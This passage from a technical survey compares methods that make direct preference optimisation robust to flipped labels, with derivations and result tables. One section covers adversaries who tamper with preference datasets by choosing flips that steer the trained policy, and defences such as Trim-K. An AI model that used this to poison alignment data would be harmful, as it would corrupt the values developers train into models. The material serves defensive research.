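The estimated flip rate is one minus this, with a floor of zero. (The printed formula has "min" where it needs "max".) The estimate is exact if the policy gives every clean label probability 1 and every flipped label probability 0.

The method needs no clean data, but it assumes that flipped labels are very unlikely under the true preferences. This assumption fails when the two answers are close in quality. If every pair has a true reward gap of 1 and no label is flipped, the method still estimates a flip rate of 14% when the policy's margins are exactly right. If training has pushed the margins to extremes, as the default loss tends to do, the estimate is 27%, which is how often the better answer loses a comparison under Bradley–Terry.

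Fujisawa and colleagues first tested the method on film reviews, using the same set-up that Chowdhury and colleagues had used for rDPO. The results below are for different values of γ, with 40% of the 10,000 training labels flipped. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| γ | Mean reward | Estimated flip rate | Precision of flags | Share of flips found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
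| 1 | 0.898 | 25% | 0.64 | 40% |
| 2 | 0.942 | 24% | 0.93 | 55% |
| 4 | 0.945 | 31% | 0.89 | 69% |
| 6 | 0.956 | 41% | 0.83 | 86% |
| 8 | 0.947 | 44% | 0.79 | 86% |

The estimate at the default setting is accurate up to 20% flips and then levels off. Estimates on the same data range from 24% to 44% depending on γ, so a developer who doesn't know the flip rate can't tell from them which γ to trust. The rewards vary much less, at least from γ = 2 upwards.

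Detection of flipped labels was nearly perfect for two models, of 1.5 and 2.8 billion parameters, on a curated version of Anthropic's dialogue data. But GPT-4 wrote the preferred answers in that dataset, so a policy could find the flipped labels by learning to recognise GPT-4's style, which is much easier than judging two answers of similar origin.

On Anthropic's original data, with no added flips, the estimated flip rate was about 25%, which probably includes many close calls. Among the flagged pairs, Fujisawa and colleagues often found prompts that a model should refuse, where both answers supplied the requested information. Neither label is right for such a pair, so swapping them would not help. Removing the flagged pairs improved every method the team retrained, and plain DPO on the filtered data beat Hölder-DPO on the original data. Filtering can evidently help even when the flagged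 labels aren't flips.

### ROPO: a bounded loss and a filter

Liang and colleagues also keep DPO's margin and replace the logarithmic loss. Their method, ROPO, adds a second term to it:

loss = 4α/(1 + α)² × [−log σ(m) + α σ(−m)].

The new term, σ(−m), is the probability that the policy gives to the opposite label, so it lies between 0 and 1. Its gradient weight is σ(m)σ(−m), which approaches zero as m becomes large and positive or large and negative. The parameter α, 14 by default, controls how much this term dominates. The factor in front scales the largest gradient weight to 1.

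The noise-tolerance claim concerns the bounded term alone. Since σ(−m) + σ(m) = 1, its average over random flips is

(1 − 2ε)σ(−m) + ε,

so the best policy is the same with and without flips, by the same argument as for Hölder-DPO at γ = 2. The conditions are a constant flip rate below one half, enough data to average over and training that finds the minimum. Liang and colleagues prove that the best preference probability is then 1 whenever the better answer's clean probability exceeds one half, and 0 when it is below. The guarantee therefore covers which answer wins but not by how much.

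ROPO keeps some of the DPO loss to soften this, but loses exact tolerance as a result. With α = 14, many labels and no flips, an answer with p = 0.9 gets a fitted probability of 0.99, and one with p = 0.6 gets 0.89. Flipping 20% of the labels lowers the fitted probability for p = 0.9 from 0.99 to 0.97, whereas under DPO it would fall from 0.90 to 0.74. ROPO is therefore much less sensitive to flips, but it is overconfident even without them. The full loss doesn't redescend either, because its weight levels off at 4α/(1 + α)², or about 0.25, on strongly contradicted pairs.

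ROPO also removes suspect pairs. Liang and colleagues give each pair a weight between 0 and 1, fix the sum of the weights at 80% of the number of pairs, and minimise the weighted loss over both the policy and the weights. For a fixed policy, the best weights are 1 for the 80% of pairs with the lowest losses and 0 for the rest, which are dropped. The algorithm alternates between training and filtering. Neither step can increase the objective, so its value converges, but convergence doesn't guarantee that the dropped labels are wrong.

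Liang and colleagues argue that the bounded term separates flipped from correct labels better than the DPO loss does. Their theorem requires the policy's preference probabilities to be within one half of their final values, which are 0 or 1, so the policy must already favour the better answer in each pair. But the DPO loss also separates the labels under that condition, because both losses decrease as the margin grows and so rank pairs identically for any given policy. The advantage must therefore come from training a better policy, and there is some evidence that it does. After Llama-2-7B was trained on summary pairs with added label flips, the fifth of pairs with the highest losses had 60% flipped labels under ROPO and about 34% under DPO.

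A filter can discard prompts that matter, such as one meant to reduce occupational discrimination. ROPO therefore samples new answers to each discarded prompt, pairs them with the two original answers, labels the original as the better answer in each pair, and adds the pair with the lowest loss to the training data. This label is wrong when the model's answer is better than the original, which becomes more likely as models improve.

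An ablation with Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback separates the components. The figures are win rates against an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, with GPT-4 as the judge:

| Version | No added flips | 20% | 40% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 90.6% | 86.2% | 82.7% |
| With the bounded term | 89.2% | 87.6% | 86.3% |
| With filtering as well | 89.4% | 88.2% | 88.1% |
| With new answers as well | 91.1% | 88.6% | 87.7% |

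Liang and colleagues call filtering the most effective part, but at both noise levels the bounded term contributes about twice as much.

### Dr. DPO: a soft minimum over pairs

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, leave the DPO loss of each pair unchanged and replace the way training averages these losses. With L for the DPO loss of one pair and E for the average over the dataset, their distributionally robustified DPO (Dr. DPO) minimises

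−β′ log E[exp(−L/β′)].

As β′ grows, this approaches the ordinary average of L. As β′ shrinks towards zero, it approaches the smallest loss in the dataset.

The closed-form policy derivation explains what happens in between. There, maximising average reward minus β times a KL divergence gave the value β log Z, where Z was the reference policy's average of exp(r/β). Now put the recorded dataset P in the place of the reference policy, a reweighted dataset Q in the place of the policy, and −L in the place of the reward. The same algebra gives

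−β′ log E_P[exp(−L/β′)] = min over Q of { E_Q[L] + β′ KL(Q ‖ P) }.

The best Q weights each pair in proportion to exp(−L/β′), so Dr. DPO trains on a nearby dataset in which low-loss pairs are more common. In an example from Wu and colleagues, two pairs have losses of 0.1 and 1.0. At β′ = 0.1, their weights are 2.0 and 0.0, so training ignores the second pair. At β′ = 1, the default, the weights are 1.42 and 0.58.

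Since exp(−L) = σ(m), Dr. DPO's loss at the default β′ = 1 is −log E[σ(m)]. Minimising it is the same as minimising the average of σ(−m), which is ROPO's bounded term. Like that term, it is therefore exactly tolerant to random flips but does not reflect the strength of preferences.

When β′ is above 1 and the policy can fit every pair separately, with many labels per pair, Dr. DPO multiplies each of DPO's margins by β′/(β′ − 1). Flips at rate ε multiply the margins of close pairs by 1 − 2ε, so setting β′ = 1/(2ε) restores them. This value is 5 at 10% flips, 2.5 at 20% and 1.25 at 40%. Wu and colleagues also found that the best β′ falls as noise rises. In the same idealised case, plain DPO with a smaller β would do equally well. In their film-review test, however, a smaller β did not bring DPO with 40% flips back to its performance on clean labels, so in real training the reweighting may do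 more than enlarge margins. With 40% flips in Anthropic's data, Dr. DPO ended slightly closer to the reference policy than DPO did, with a KL divergence of 7.96 against 8.32.

Dr. DPO's gradient weight is σ(−m) times σ(m)^(1/β′), divided by the dataset's average of σ(m)^(1/β′). When flips are rare, the dataset is almost entirely clean, so this average stays about the same as the flipped pairs become extreme, and their weight falls to zero. Fujisawa and colleagues conclude that the weight doesn't redescend because their proof averages over the flipped pairs alone, which makes the numerator and denominator shrink together. With β′ = 1/γ, Dr. DPO's weight is proportional to the weight in their theorem about Hölder-DPO.

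In practice, the average covers only the pairs in one batch. If the batch has a single pair, the logarithm and the exponential cancel, and the loss is plain DPO. Training code that processes one pair at a time and adds up the gradients therefore trains with plain DPO, without any warning.

### Opposite meanings of "distributionally robust"

Distributionally robust optimisation normally trains a model for the worst dataset within some distance of the recorded one. Wu and colleagues describe Dr. DPO in these terms, but their objective chooses the nearby dataset with the highest log-likelihood, which is the best case. In their paper, reweighting raises the total log-likelihood of the example's two pairs from −1.1 to −0.2.

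The confusion also affects their main theorem, which states that, with enough data, the Dr. DPO loss is an upper bound on the loss under a distribution within a given KL radius of the recorded one. This can't hold for every such distribution, because the recorded distribution is itself within the radius and, by Jensen's inequality, its average loss is never below the Dr. DPO loss. In the example, the average is 0.55 and the Dr. DPO loss at β′ = 1 is 0.45.

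Kullback–Leibler DPO (KLDPO), which Zaiyan Xu and colleagues proposed in 2025, does prepare for the worst case. Changing the minimum to a maximum and the sign of the penalty gives

max over Q of { E_Q[L] − τ KL(Q ‖ P) } = τ log E_P[exp(L/τ)],

where τ plays the role of β′. The weights are now proportional to exp(+L/τ). At τ = 1, the pairs with losses of 0.1 and 1.0 get weights of 0.58 and 1.42, the reverse of Dr. DPO's. The same group's Wasserstein DPO (WDPO) measures distance by how far the pairs themselves would have to change, and in practice penalises a loss that changes steeply with its input. Both methods keep DPO's margin and its loss for each pair, and replace the average over the recorded dataset with a worst case over nearby datasets.

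The next table compares gradient weights, scaled so that each loss has weight 1 at a margin of zero. The settings are γ = 2, α = 14, β′ = 1 and τ = 1.

| Margin in the label's direction | DPO | ROPO | Dr. DPO | Hölder-DPO | KLDPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −5 | 1.99 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.0007 | 148 |
| −2 | 1.76 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 7.4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
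| 5 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.0007 | 0.007 |

The right choice depends on why a pair has a high loss. If the label is probably a flip, a developer should reduce its weight, and KLDPO would make the damage far worse. If the label is correct but comes from a group under-represented in the dataset, a worst-case method such as KLDPO is better. Suppose that 90% of annotators like long answers and 10% like short ones, but half of the eventual users like short ones. The policy learns to prefer length, so the minority's labels have the highest losses. KLDPO gives these labels more weight, which prepares the policy for its users, while Dr. DPO treats them almost as noise. A developer can't tell from the loss alone which situation applies. Fujisawa and colleagues acknowledge that their method takes the majority view as the truth, and recommend worst-case methods where minority views matter.

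DPO-PRO, also from 2025, hedges over much less. It keeps the pairs and their frequencies fixed and treats only the preference probability of each pair as uncertain. Suppose the developer's estimate of that probability is q, and the true value may lie anywhere within δ of it. Swapping a label changes the DPO loss by exactly m, so the worst-case loss is the expected DPO loss at q plus

δ|m|.

This penalty discourages large margins in either direction. The fitted probability is q − δ when q exceeds one half by more than δ, and one half when q is within δ of it. At q = 0.74 and δ = 0.1, the margin falls from 1.05 to 0.58. DPO-PRO replaces a point estimate of the preference with an interval, which makes the fit more cautious, as label smoothing does. It doesn't undo the shrinkage that flipped labels cause, but unlike KLDPO, it never gives one contradicted pair a huge weight.

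### Learned weights and weights for single tokens

Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, multiply each pair's DPO loss by a weight from a small network. They train the network to keep the policy's preferences consistent when the prompt is translated into Chinese and back. This is a bilevel problem, with policy training nested inside weight training. They prove that ideal weights recover the clean optimum if the weight training uses clean preferences. Without clean preferences, the learned weights separated flipped pairs from the others well on summaries with 20% of labels flipped (averaging 0.33 for flipped pairs and 0.72 for the others), but hardly at all on dialogue with 40% flipped (0.50 and 0.52).

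Zhu and colleagues' method, PORT, weights individual tokens. It gives less weight to positions where the token in the answer labelled worse is unusually probable compared with the token at the same position in the other answer. PORT changes an earlier step than the other methods do, because its weighted sum of token log-ratios is no longer DPO's margin, the difference between two implicit rewards. It therefore loses the link to the closed-form optimal policy. At the published settings every weight lies between 1.1 and 2.0, so PORT also enlarges all the log-ratios, much as a higher β would. Zhu and colleagues group wDPO, another 2026 method, with Dr. DPO as methods that act on whole answers and so keep DPO's margin.

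### Correct labels on difficult pairs

The common objection to all methods that reduce weights is that a high loss can also come from a correct label on a difficult pair. Those labels are often the most valuable, because they correct mistakes that the policy would otherwise keep. The exact likelihood has the same weakness, but it is more severe in Hölder-DPO. At a margin of −5, its default setting gives a pair about 1/1,400 of the weight it had at the start of training.

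Whether down-weighting helps also depends on when in training it is applied. If labels flip at a constant rate, Zhu and colleagues guarantee a benefit only when that rate exceeds the average DPO weight on clean pairs. This weight starts at 0.5, so the condition initially fails for any flip rate below one half. They note that reducing a pair's weight at this stage removes more clean signal than noise. At 20% flips, the condition holds only once the clean margins reach about 1.4.

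At their default settings, Hölder-DPO and Dr. DPO give the most weight to pairs with a margin of zero, which is every pair's margin when training begins. A difficult pair therefore starts with full influence and loses it only if training on other pairs pushes the policy against its label. This gives some protection to a correctly labelled pair that resembles others with correct labels, but it doesn't help when annotators share a bias that the policy learns.

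ROPO's minimum weight of about 0.25 is a reasonable compromise because it lets a correct label that the policy has got badly wrong still influence training. Flipped labels also keep some influence, so the method loses the redescending property. In Liang and colleagues' ablation, adding the bounded term lowered the win rate from 90.6% to 89.2% when they had flipped no labels, and raised it by 3.7 points when they had flipped 40%. The drop on the original data is small enough to be chance, but it is consistent with the objection that the bounded term gives too little weight to some correct labels.

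## Flips chosen by an adversary

An adversary who tampers with a preference dataset can choose the flips that move the policy furthest, or those that move it towards a policy the adversary wants. Corrections designed for a constant flip rate then lose their guarantee, even if the developer knows exactly how many labels are wrong.

### Why rDPO's correction stops cancelling

Reversing a label adds the pair's margin to its DPO loss. Measure every margin in the direction of the clean label, and suppose an adversary has reversed a share ε of the labels. Averaged over the dataset, plain DPO's loss then differs from the clean loss by

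ε × (average margin of the reversed pairs).

For rDPO with the correct ε, the difference is

[ε/(1 − 2ε)] × (average margin of the reversed pairs − average margin of all pairs).

When flips are random and independent, the reversed pairs' average margin equals the overall average, apart from sampling error, so rDPO is unbiased. An adversary can choose pairs whose average margin is different, and more data doesn't remove the resulting error. The factor in front is also larger for rDPO than for plain DPO, at 0.75 compared with 0.3 when ε = 0.3. If both averages are positive, rDPO's error exceeds plain DPO's when the reversed pairs' average margin is more than 1/(2ε) times the overall average, or 1.67 times at this flip rate.

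### The same shift at every stage of training

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, propose a defence for log-linear policies. (They are a different group from the one behind CPO.) Such a policy has the form

π(y|x) ∝ exp(θ·ψ(x, y)),

where θ holds the weights and the feature vector ψ has length at most 1. Let v be the features of the answer labelled better minus those of the other answer. The margin is β(θ − θ_ref)·v, and the DPO gradient for the pair is −βσ(−m)v. Reversing the label changes the gradient to βσ(m)v. Since σ(m) + σ(−m) = 1, the reversal shifts the gradient by exactly βv, whatever the value of θ.

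Yang and colleagues use the length of this shift, β‖v‖, as the pair's score. Swapping the answers changes the sign of v but not its length, so a developer can compute the score before training, even from data that may already be corrupted. The score measures how much a reversal could affect training, not how likely one is to have occurred. If two answers have nearly identical features, their score is close to zero and reversing their label has little effect on training.

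In a network whose features change during training, flipping a label shifts the gradient of that pair's loss by β[∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x)]. This shift depends on the current parameters, so scores computed at the start of training can go out of date.

### Trimming the highest scores

The first defence, Trim-K, deletes the K pairs with the highest scores and runs DPO on the rest. The developer chooses K as an upper limit on the number of reversed labels. A second version, Soft-Trim-K, keeps every pair but gives the pair at rank r, for r up to K, the weight

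exp(−(K + 1 − r)/τ).

In the main experiment (K = 48,000, τ = 20,000), this weight rises from 0.09 for the highest-scoring pair to almost 1 at the cutoff.

Trimming introduces an error even when every label is right, because the retained pairs have a different average gradient from the full dataset. Yang and colleagues separate this bias from the surviving effect of the flips. Let N be the number of pairs and δ the highest score that remains after trimming. For every possible set of up to K reversed labels, Trim-K's gradient differs from that of clean DPO by at most

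(bias from trimming) + Kδ/(N − K).

The bias is at most (Kδ + S)/N, where S is the sum of the K deleted scores.

These bounds do not show that trimming helps. With no defence, K reversals shift the average gradient by at most S/N, which never exceeds the explicit bound for Trim-K. If K is 30% of the dataset and every pair has the same score s, the bound is 0.30s for plain DPO and 1.03s for Trim-K. Trimming can still do better than plain DPO when a few pairs have far higher scores than the rest and the actual bias is well below its bound. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't rank the methods.

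A second theorem turns the gradient error into a distance between policies. It assumes that:

- training uses full-batch gradient descent with a small step size, starting from the same point with and without the attack;
- the parameters always stay within a distance R of the reference policy's;
- the retained features vary in every direction that training uses.

If Δ bounds the gradient error, the attacked and clean parameters never differ by more than Δ/μ, and the KL divergence between the two policies is at most ½(Δ/μ)² for any prompt. The constant μ is the product of β², the smallest slope of the logistic curve in the allowed region, and the smallest eigenvalue of the retained features' covariance matrix. If μ were zero, the gap between the parameters could grow in proportion to the number of training steps.

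However, μ can be very small. In one of the tests described next, the attacked Trim-K run ended 32 away from the clean run, so R was at least 16. Any two points in such a region are at most 2R apart, and with 384 features, the theorem improves on that limit only if Δ is below about 0.00014. But trimming 30% of the pairs makes Δ at least 0.43δ, on a scale where scores can reach 2.

Adding a quadratic penalty, (λ/2)‖θ − θ_ref‖², raises the curvature by λ. It also increases the gradient error by as much as λR, because it pulls the policy toward θ_ref and away from the clean solution.

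### Tests with 30% of labels reversed

Yang and colleagues trained on 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset built from Reddit. A frozen sentence-embedding model supplied 384 features for each answer, and training adjusted one weight per feature. They reversed 48,000 labels and set K to 48,000. They measured the KL divergence between each policy and the one that plain DPO learns from clean labels, over 100 candidate answers to each of 5,000 held-out prompts. This shows how close each policy is to clean DPO but doesn't measure the quality of the answers.

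| Method | No flips, K = 0 | Random flips | Highest-scoring pairs flipped | Targeted attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
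| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | ≈0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
| KLDPO | 0.089 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |

rDPO, with ε set to the true 0.3, is easily the best method under random flips, but it ends up further from the clean policy than plain DPO under both kinds of chosen flip. Dr. DPO does too. Because it favours low-loss pairs, the correct labels lose influence once the policy has learned the reversed ones.

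Trim-K's best result, a drop in distance from 0.155 to 0.018, comes from a test in which the adversary reversed exactly the pairs that Trim-K deletes. Training on clean data without those pairs also gives 0.018, so the remaining distance is due to the lost data.

The targeted attack, which steers training towards a particular policy, is a harder test. Trimming deleted only 42% of the flipped pairs. It lowered the share of reversed labels from 30% to 25% but also removed 27,768 correctly labelled pairs, and trimming alone left the policy further from the clean one than plain DPO did. The penalty alone reduced the distance from 0.289 to 0.1296, and adding Trim-K reduced it by a further 9%, to 0.1176. Deleting random pairs instead gave a distance about 0.009 higher, so the scores helped here, although random deletion did slightly better than deletion by score on clean data and under random flips.

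Even the penalised results are less impressive than they look. The attacker's target parameters were 40.3 from those of the clean policy, with the reference policy halfway between them. A developer who skipped preference training would therefore have ended about 20.2 from the clean policy, closer than Trim-K with the penalty, which ended 21.2 away. Under a severe attack, a method can score well on closeness to the clean policy by learning very little. WDPO and KLDPO have nearly the same KL divergence in every column, including the one with clean labels, which suggests that they hold the policy near its starting point whatever the labels are.

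### When K is wrong or nobody attacks

With K = 0, both trimming methods reduce to plain DPO. With K = 48,000 and clean labels, the distance from clean DPO is 0.018 for Trim-K and 0.007 for Soft-Trim-K. The penalty's distance on clean labels is 0.069, which is larger than plain DPO's distance of 0.041 when 30% of labels are flipped at random.

The defence is harder to justify against weaker attacks. Yang and colleagues repeated the targeted attack on 6,000 training pairs from each of three datasets, this time comparing policies on two answers per prompt. With 5% of labels reversed, the distance was 0.010 to 0.015 for plain DPO and 0.024 to 0.039 for Trim-K with the penalty, so the defence did more harm than the attack. With 30% reversed, Trim-K with the penalty was clearly better, at 0.030 to 0.071 against 0.071 to 0.120 for plain DPO, but the penalty without trimming did about as well, at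 0.032 to 0.072.

The guarantee fails if K is below the true number of flips. In practice, the penalised version was not very sensitive to K. With 20% of labels reversed and K set anywhere from 0 to 32% of the dataset, it stayed closer to the clean policy than plain DPO did on all three datasets. However, K could not be chosen reliably using held-out data. In 21 of 36 runs, the value that gave the closest match was below the true number of flips. The selection also relied on the clean policy, which a developer under attack wouldn't have.

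A small nonlinear policy with eight hidden units gave similar results. Under a 30% targeted attack, trimming lowered the penalised method's distance from 0.141 to 0.115, and recomputing the scores every 500 steps lowered it to 0.106. All these policies used frozen features, so the tests don't show how trimming would work when a developer fine-tunes a whole language model.

### The error that more labels cannot remove

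Suppose an answer wins 55% of clean comparisons, and an adversary flips a tenth of all the labels so that it wins only 45%. The corrupted dataset then looks exactly like a clean one in which the answer wins 45%, however many labels there are. The theory behind R3M, in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024), avoids this problem by assuming that the corrupted share shrinks to zero as the dataset grows.

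Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, bound the error that a fixed share of corrupted labels leaves behind. Their adversary inspects the whole dataset and then sets up to a share α of the labels at will. For log-linear policies and clean labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model, they prove that rDPO's average reward falls short of the optimal policy's by an amount of order

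(B√κ/γ) × (√α + √(d/n)/(1 − 2ε)).

Here B is the upper limit on the length of θ, and n, d, κ (coverage) and γ (the smallest slope of the logistic curve) are as in the bound of Chowdhury and colleagues. The formula applies when the adversary flips labels first and random flips at a known rate ε follow. More labels shrink the second term but not √α. At α = 1%, √α is 0.1 before it is multiplied by the large factor 1/γ, so the bound describes how the error scales but is far too loose to predict its size.

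If the features vary by at least ξ in every direction, the lasting error in the learned parameters is of order α/(γξ) instead. The proof uses the same fixed shift as Trim-K's analysis. Each changed label moves the gradient by a limited amount, so changing a share α of the labels moves the average gradient by at most a constant times α. With no adversary, the theorem also improves on Chowdhury and colleagues' result for random flips by removing the term that shrank only as n^(−1/4).

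Randomised response, a standard privacy technique, flips each label with a known probability ε before the developer sees it, so that no single record reveals an annotator's choice with certainty. rDPO compensates by magnifying the labels' effect. If an adversary tampers with the labels after randomisation, rDPO magnifies the tampering too, and √α becomes √α/(1 − 2ε), which is about four times as large at ε = 0.38.

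Zhou and colleagues looked for this effect by training GPT-2 Large on 1,697 synthetic choices between cautious and risky financial decisions. At that privacy level, tampering with 10% of labels before randomisation gave a win rate of 64.4% over the supervised model, and tampering afterwards gave 58.6%. But the tampered labels were a random subset, and tampering after randomisation left about 44% of all labels wrong, compared with 40% for tampering before it. The extra wrong labels may explain some of the gap.

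Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, let the adversary alter the features of the answers as well as the labels. They study RLHF, not DPO, and assume rewards are linear in the features. Their method fits the reward model to the fraction 1 − α of the data that the model explains best, much as ROPO's filter does. It then chooses a policy cautiously, allowing for every reward function that remains plausible.

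The guarantees depend on the data's coverage. If the data cover every direction of the feature space, the lasting error is nearly proportional to α. If they cover only the directions that matter for the target policy, the error is of order α^(1/4), which improves to √α under a further condition on that policy's average features. For α = 1%, these errors are roughly 0.01, 0.32 and 0.10, ignoring constants.

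Zhou and colleagues found a reversed inequality in the proof of the first result, a mistake that had hidden a factor of 1/γ. In the July 2026 version, the theorem includes a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the features. Zhou and colleagues also show that when only labels are corrupt and coverage is full, ordinary maximum likelihood achieves an error proportional to α without discarding any data.

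All these guarantees concern linear models. *SquareχPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to general classes of policies by replacing the logarithmic loss with the squared error (1 − σ(m))², which never exceeds 1. Apart from a constant, this is Hölder-DPO's training loss at γ = 1. The method also adds the ratio π/π_ref to the log-ratio inside the margin, which discourages answers that the reference policy rarely gives. As a result, the data need to cover only the target policy. However, the adversary is weaker because it corrupts each label independently with probability α, so it can't concentrate its flips on the pairs where they would do the most damage.

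## How the methods compare in tests

Most papers on noisy labels compare a new method with a few older ones, and each paper uses its own models, data and judge, so their scores can't be combined into one ranking. Comparisons that train several methods on the same data give better evidence. Luo and colleagues and Cho and colleagues ran the two widest of these to test their own methods, RW-DPO and PLC-DPO. *Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026), by a different group, compared random flips with flips that depend on answer length. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026) compared DPO, IPO and rDPO, all developed by other groups.

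| Comparison | Models | Training data | Flips | Measure | Runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Luo and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | UltraFeedback | Random, 0–30% | Win rate, judged by a reward model | 3 |
| Cho and colleagues | Three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters | Four datasets | None added in the main test | Win rate, same judge | 1 |
| Cho, Kim and Kim | Pythia-2.8B | Anthropic's dialogues | Random or tied to length, 0–40% | Accuracy on held-out pairs, no judge | No repeats reported |
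| Afzali and colleagues | OPT-13B, Qwen2.5-14B | Dialogues, summaries, UltraFeedback | None added | Share of answers that a reward model scores above the starting model's | 1 |

### Random flips on UltraFeedback

Luo and colleagues flipped labels at random in a set of 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs and trained each policy for two epochs. They gave rDPO and conservative DPO the true flip rate. They then used Skywork-Reward-V2, an open reward model with 8 billion parameters, to compare each policy's answers to 2,000 prompts with those of DPO trained on clean labels. A score of 50% means the policy did as well as clean-label DPO. The last column shows how often each policy's margin agreed with the label on clean held-out pairs, averaged over the three flip rates.

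| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | Held-out accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% | 65.2% |
| rDPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% | 64.6% |
| Conservative DPO | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% | 66.2% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% | 62.4% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% | 63.0% |

Plain DPO's loss of about 8 points when 20% of labels are flipped is probably typical. *TLRS-DPO* (2026), which proposes a way to weight individual tokens, reports that the same flip rate lowered DPO's result on AlpacaEval 2 by 8.7%.

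rDPO recovers part of the loss at every flip rate, but it doesn't reach clean-label DPO. That is what its theory predicts. With 30% flips it needs 6.25 times as many labels for the same guaranteed error, so these 19,852 labels are worth about 3,200 clean ones.

Conservative DPO does worse than DPO with no correction because smoothing further shrinks margins that the flipped labels have already shrunk. With 30% of labels flipped, smoothing lowers the limit on the margins from 0.85 to 0.32. It does guard against memorising flipped labels, but the policies in these tests seem to have suffered more from changing too little during training. DPO trained for one epoch on clean labels won only 37.8% of comparisons with DPO trained for two, so the second epoch still helped a great deal.

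The paper's simulations support this explanation. When flips depended on a feature, the angle between the learned and true directions with smoothing was within 0.001 radians of DPO's. Smoothing still increased the overall error at every flip rate (from 0.602 to 0.645 at 20%, for example) because it made the size of the margins less accurate.

Fitting smaller margins can help when noise is high. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) tested one method that does this, DPO-PRO, on UltraFeedback with switched labels. As judged by a language model, most versions of DPO-PRO did worse than DPO and Dr. DPO at low noise, but all of them did better at high noise. Conservative DPO showed no such advantage at higher flip rates. Memorisation may have been a bigger problem in the DPO-PRO runs, but the results don't show whether it was.

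The steady scores of PLC-DPO and RW-DPO also depend on the length of training. After one epoch, both methods' scores fell as the share of flipped labels rose, from 48.5% to 32.6% for PLC-DPO and from 48.8% to 31.6% for RW-DPO. All these scores are against two-epoch DPO on clean labels. Both methods judge labels by the policy's margins, which are not very informative until the policy has learned something.

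rDPO and DPO were almost level after one epoch, at 26.8% and 26.4% with 30% flips. The two methods start with nearly the same updates, because rDPO at first only enlarges the steps and the AdamW optimiser largely undoes that.

### Why an untargeted correction still helps

PLC-DPO and RW-DPO had almost the same average win rate, but they corrected different pairs. At a 20% flip rate, 43% of RW-DPO's total correction fell on flipped pairs, compared with 20% of PLC-DPO's. Random targeting would also give 20%, and PLC-DPO's share matched the flip rate at 10% and 30% too.

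PLC-DPO gave the reversed label an average weight of 10–12%. Spreading that weight evenly over all pairs would be label smoothing with ε of about 0.11, and smoothing did worse than plain DPO in this test. PLC-DPO must therefore gain from how its correction varies between pairs, even though Luo and colleagues measured that variation and found no relation to the flips.

Those weights come from the policy at the end of training, which explains part of the puzzle. In a separate run with 20% random flips, Cho and colleagues accumulated the weights over the whole of training and found an average flip weight of 0.47 on flipped pairs and 0.20 on the others. The correction may have given many flipped pairs high weights early on, then lower weights as the policy fitted the labels.

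The rest of the gain probably has little to do with flipped labels. PLC-DPO reduces the influence of labels that contradict the policy, whether or not those labels are correct, so the preferences the policy has already learned can strengthen faster. On clean labels, one epoch of PLC-DPO nearly matched the performance of two epochs of DPO. A higher learning rate or a lower β might give DPO some of the same benefit.

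Larger margins alone don't explain PLC-DPO's advantage over DPO. In an ablation on unaltered UltraFeedback with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, a version that only rescaled the margins won 51.2% of comparisons with DPO. Down-weighting uncertain pairs without reversing any gave 53.4%, and the full method gave 59.0%. PLC-DPO's lead in the main test also grew when labels were flipped, from 3.8 points with no flips to 19.5 points with 30% flipped.

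### Fifty-seven results from ten training runs

Cho and colleagues trained six robust methods, using one fixed recipe for each, on four unmodified datasets: UltraFeedback, HH-Golden (Anthropic's dialogue prompts with better preferred answers), a sample of 60,000 pairs from Nectar, and ORPO-mix-40k (a community mixture). They tested the policies on up to seven benchmarks, which gave 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark. Each figure is a win rate against DPO trained on the same data. γ-PO, which the table includes, gives each pair its own target margin.

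| Method | UltraFeedback | HH-Golden | Nectar | ORPO-mix | Mean of all 57 | Worst of all 57 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PLC-DPO | 60.7% | 74.3% | 50.6% | 50.2% | 60.5% | 41.2% |
| "rDPO" | 45.4% | 78.9% | 49.2% | 48.1% | 55.5% | 36.9% |
| Dr. DPO | 50.2% | 52.7% | 48.5% | 49.2% | 50.3% | 37.6% |
| γ-PO | 49.6% | 51.2% | 48.7% | 48.9% | 49.7% | 42.5% |
| RE-PO | 48.0% | 50.4% | 49.9% | 48.8% | 49.2% | 36.5% |
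| ROPO | 59.6% | 39.0% | 34.6% | 48.9% | 46.7% | 12.7% |

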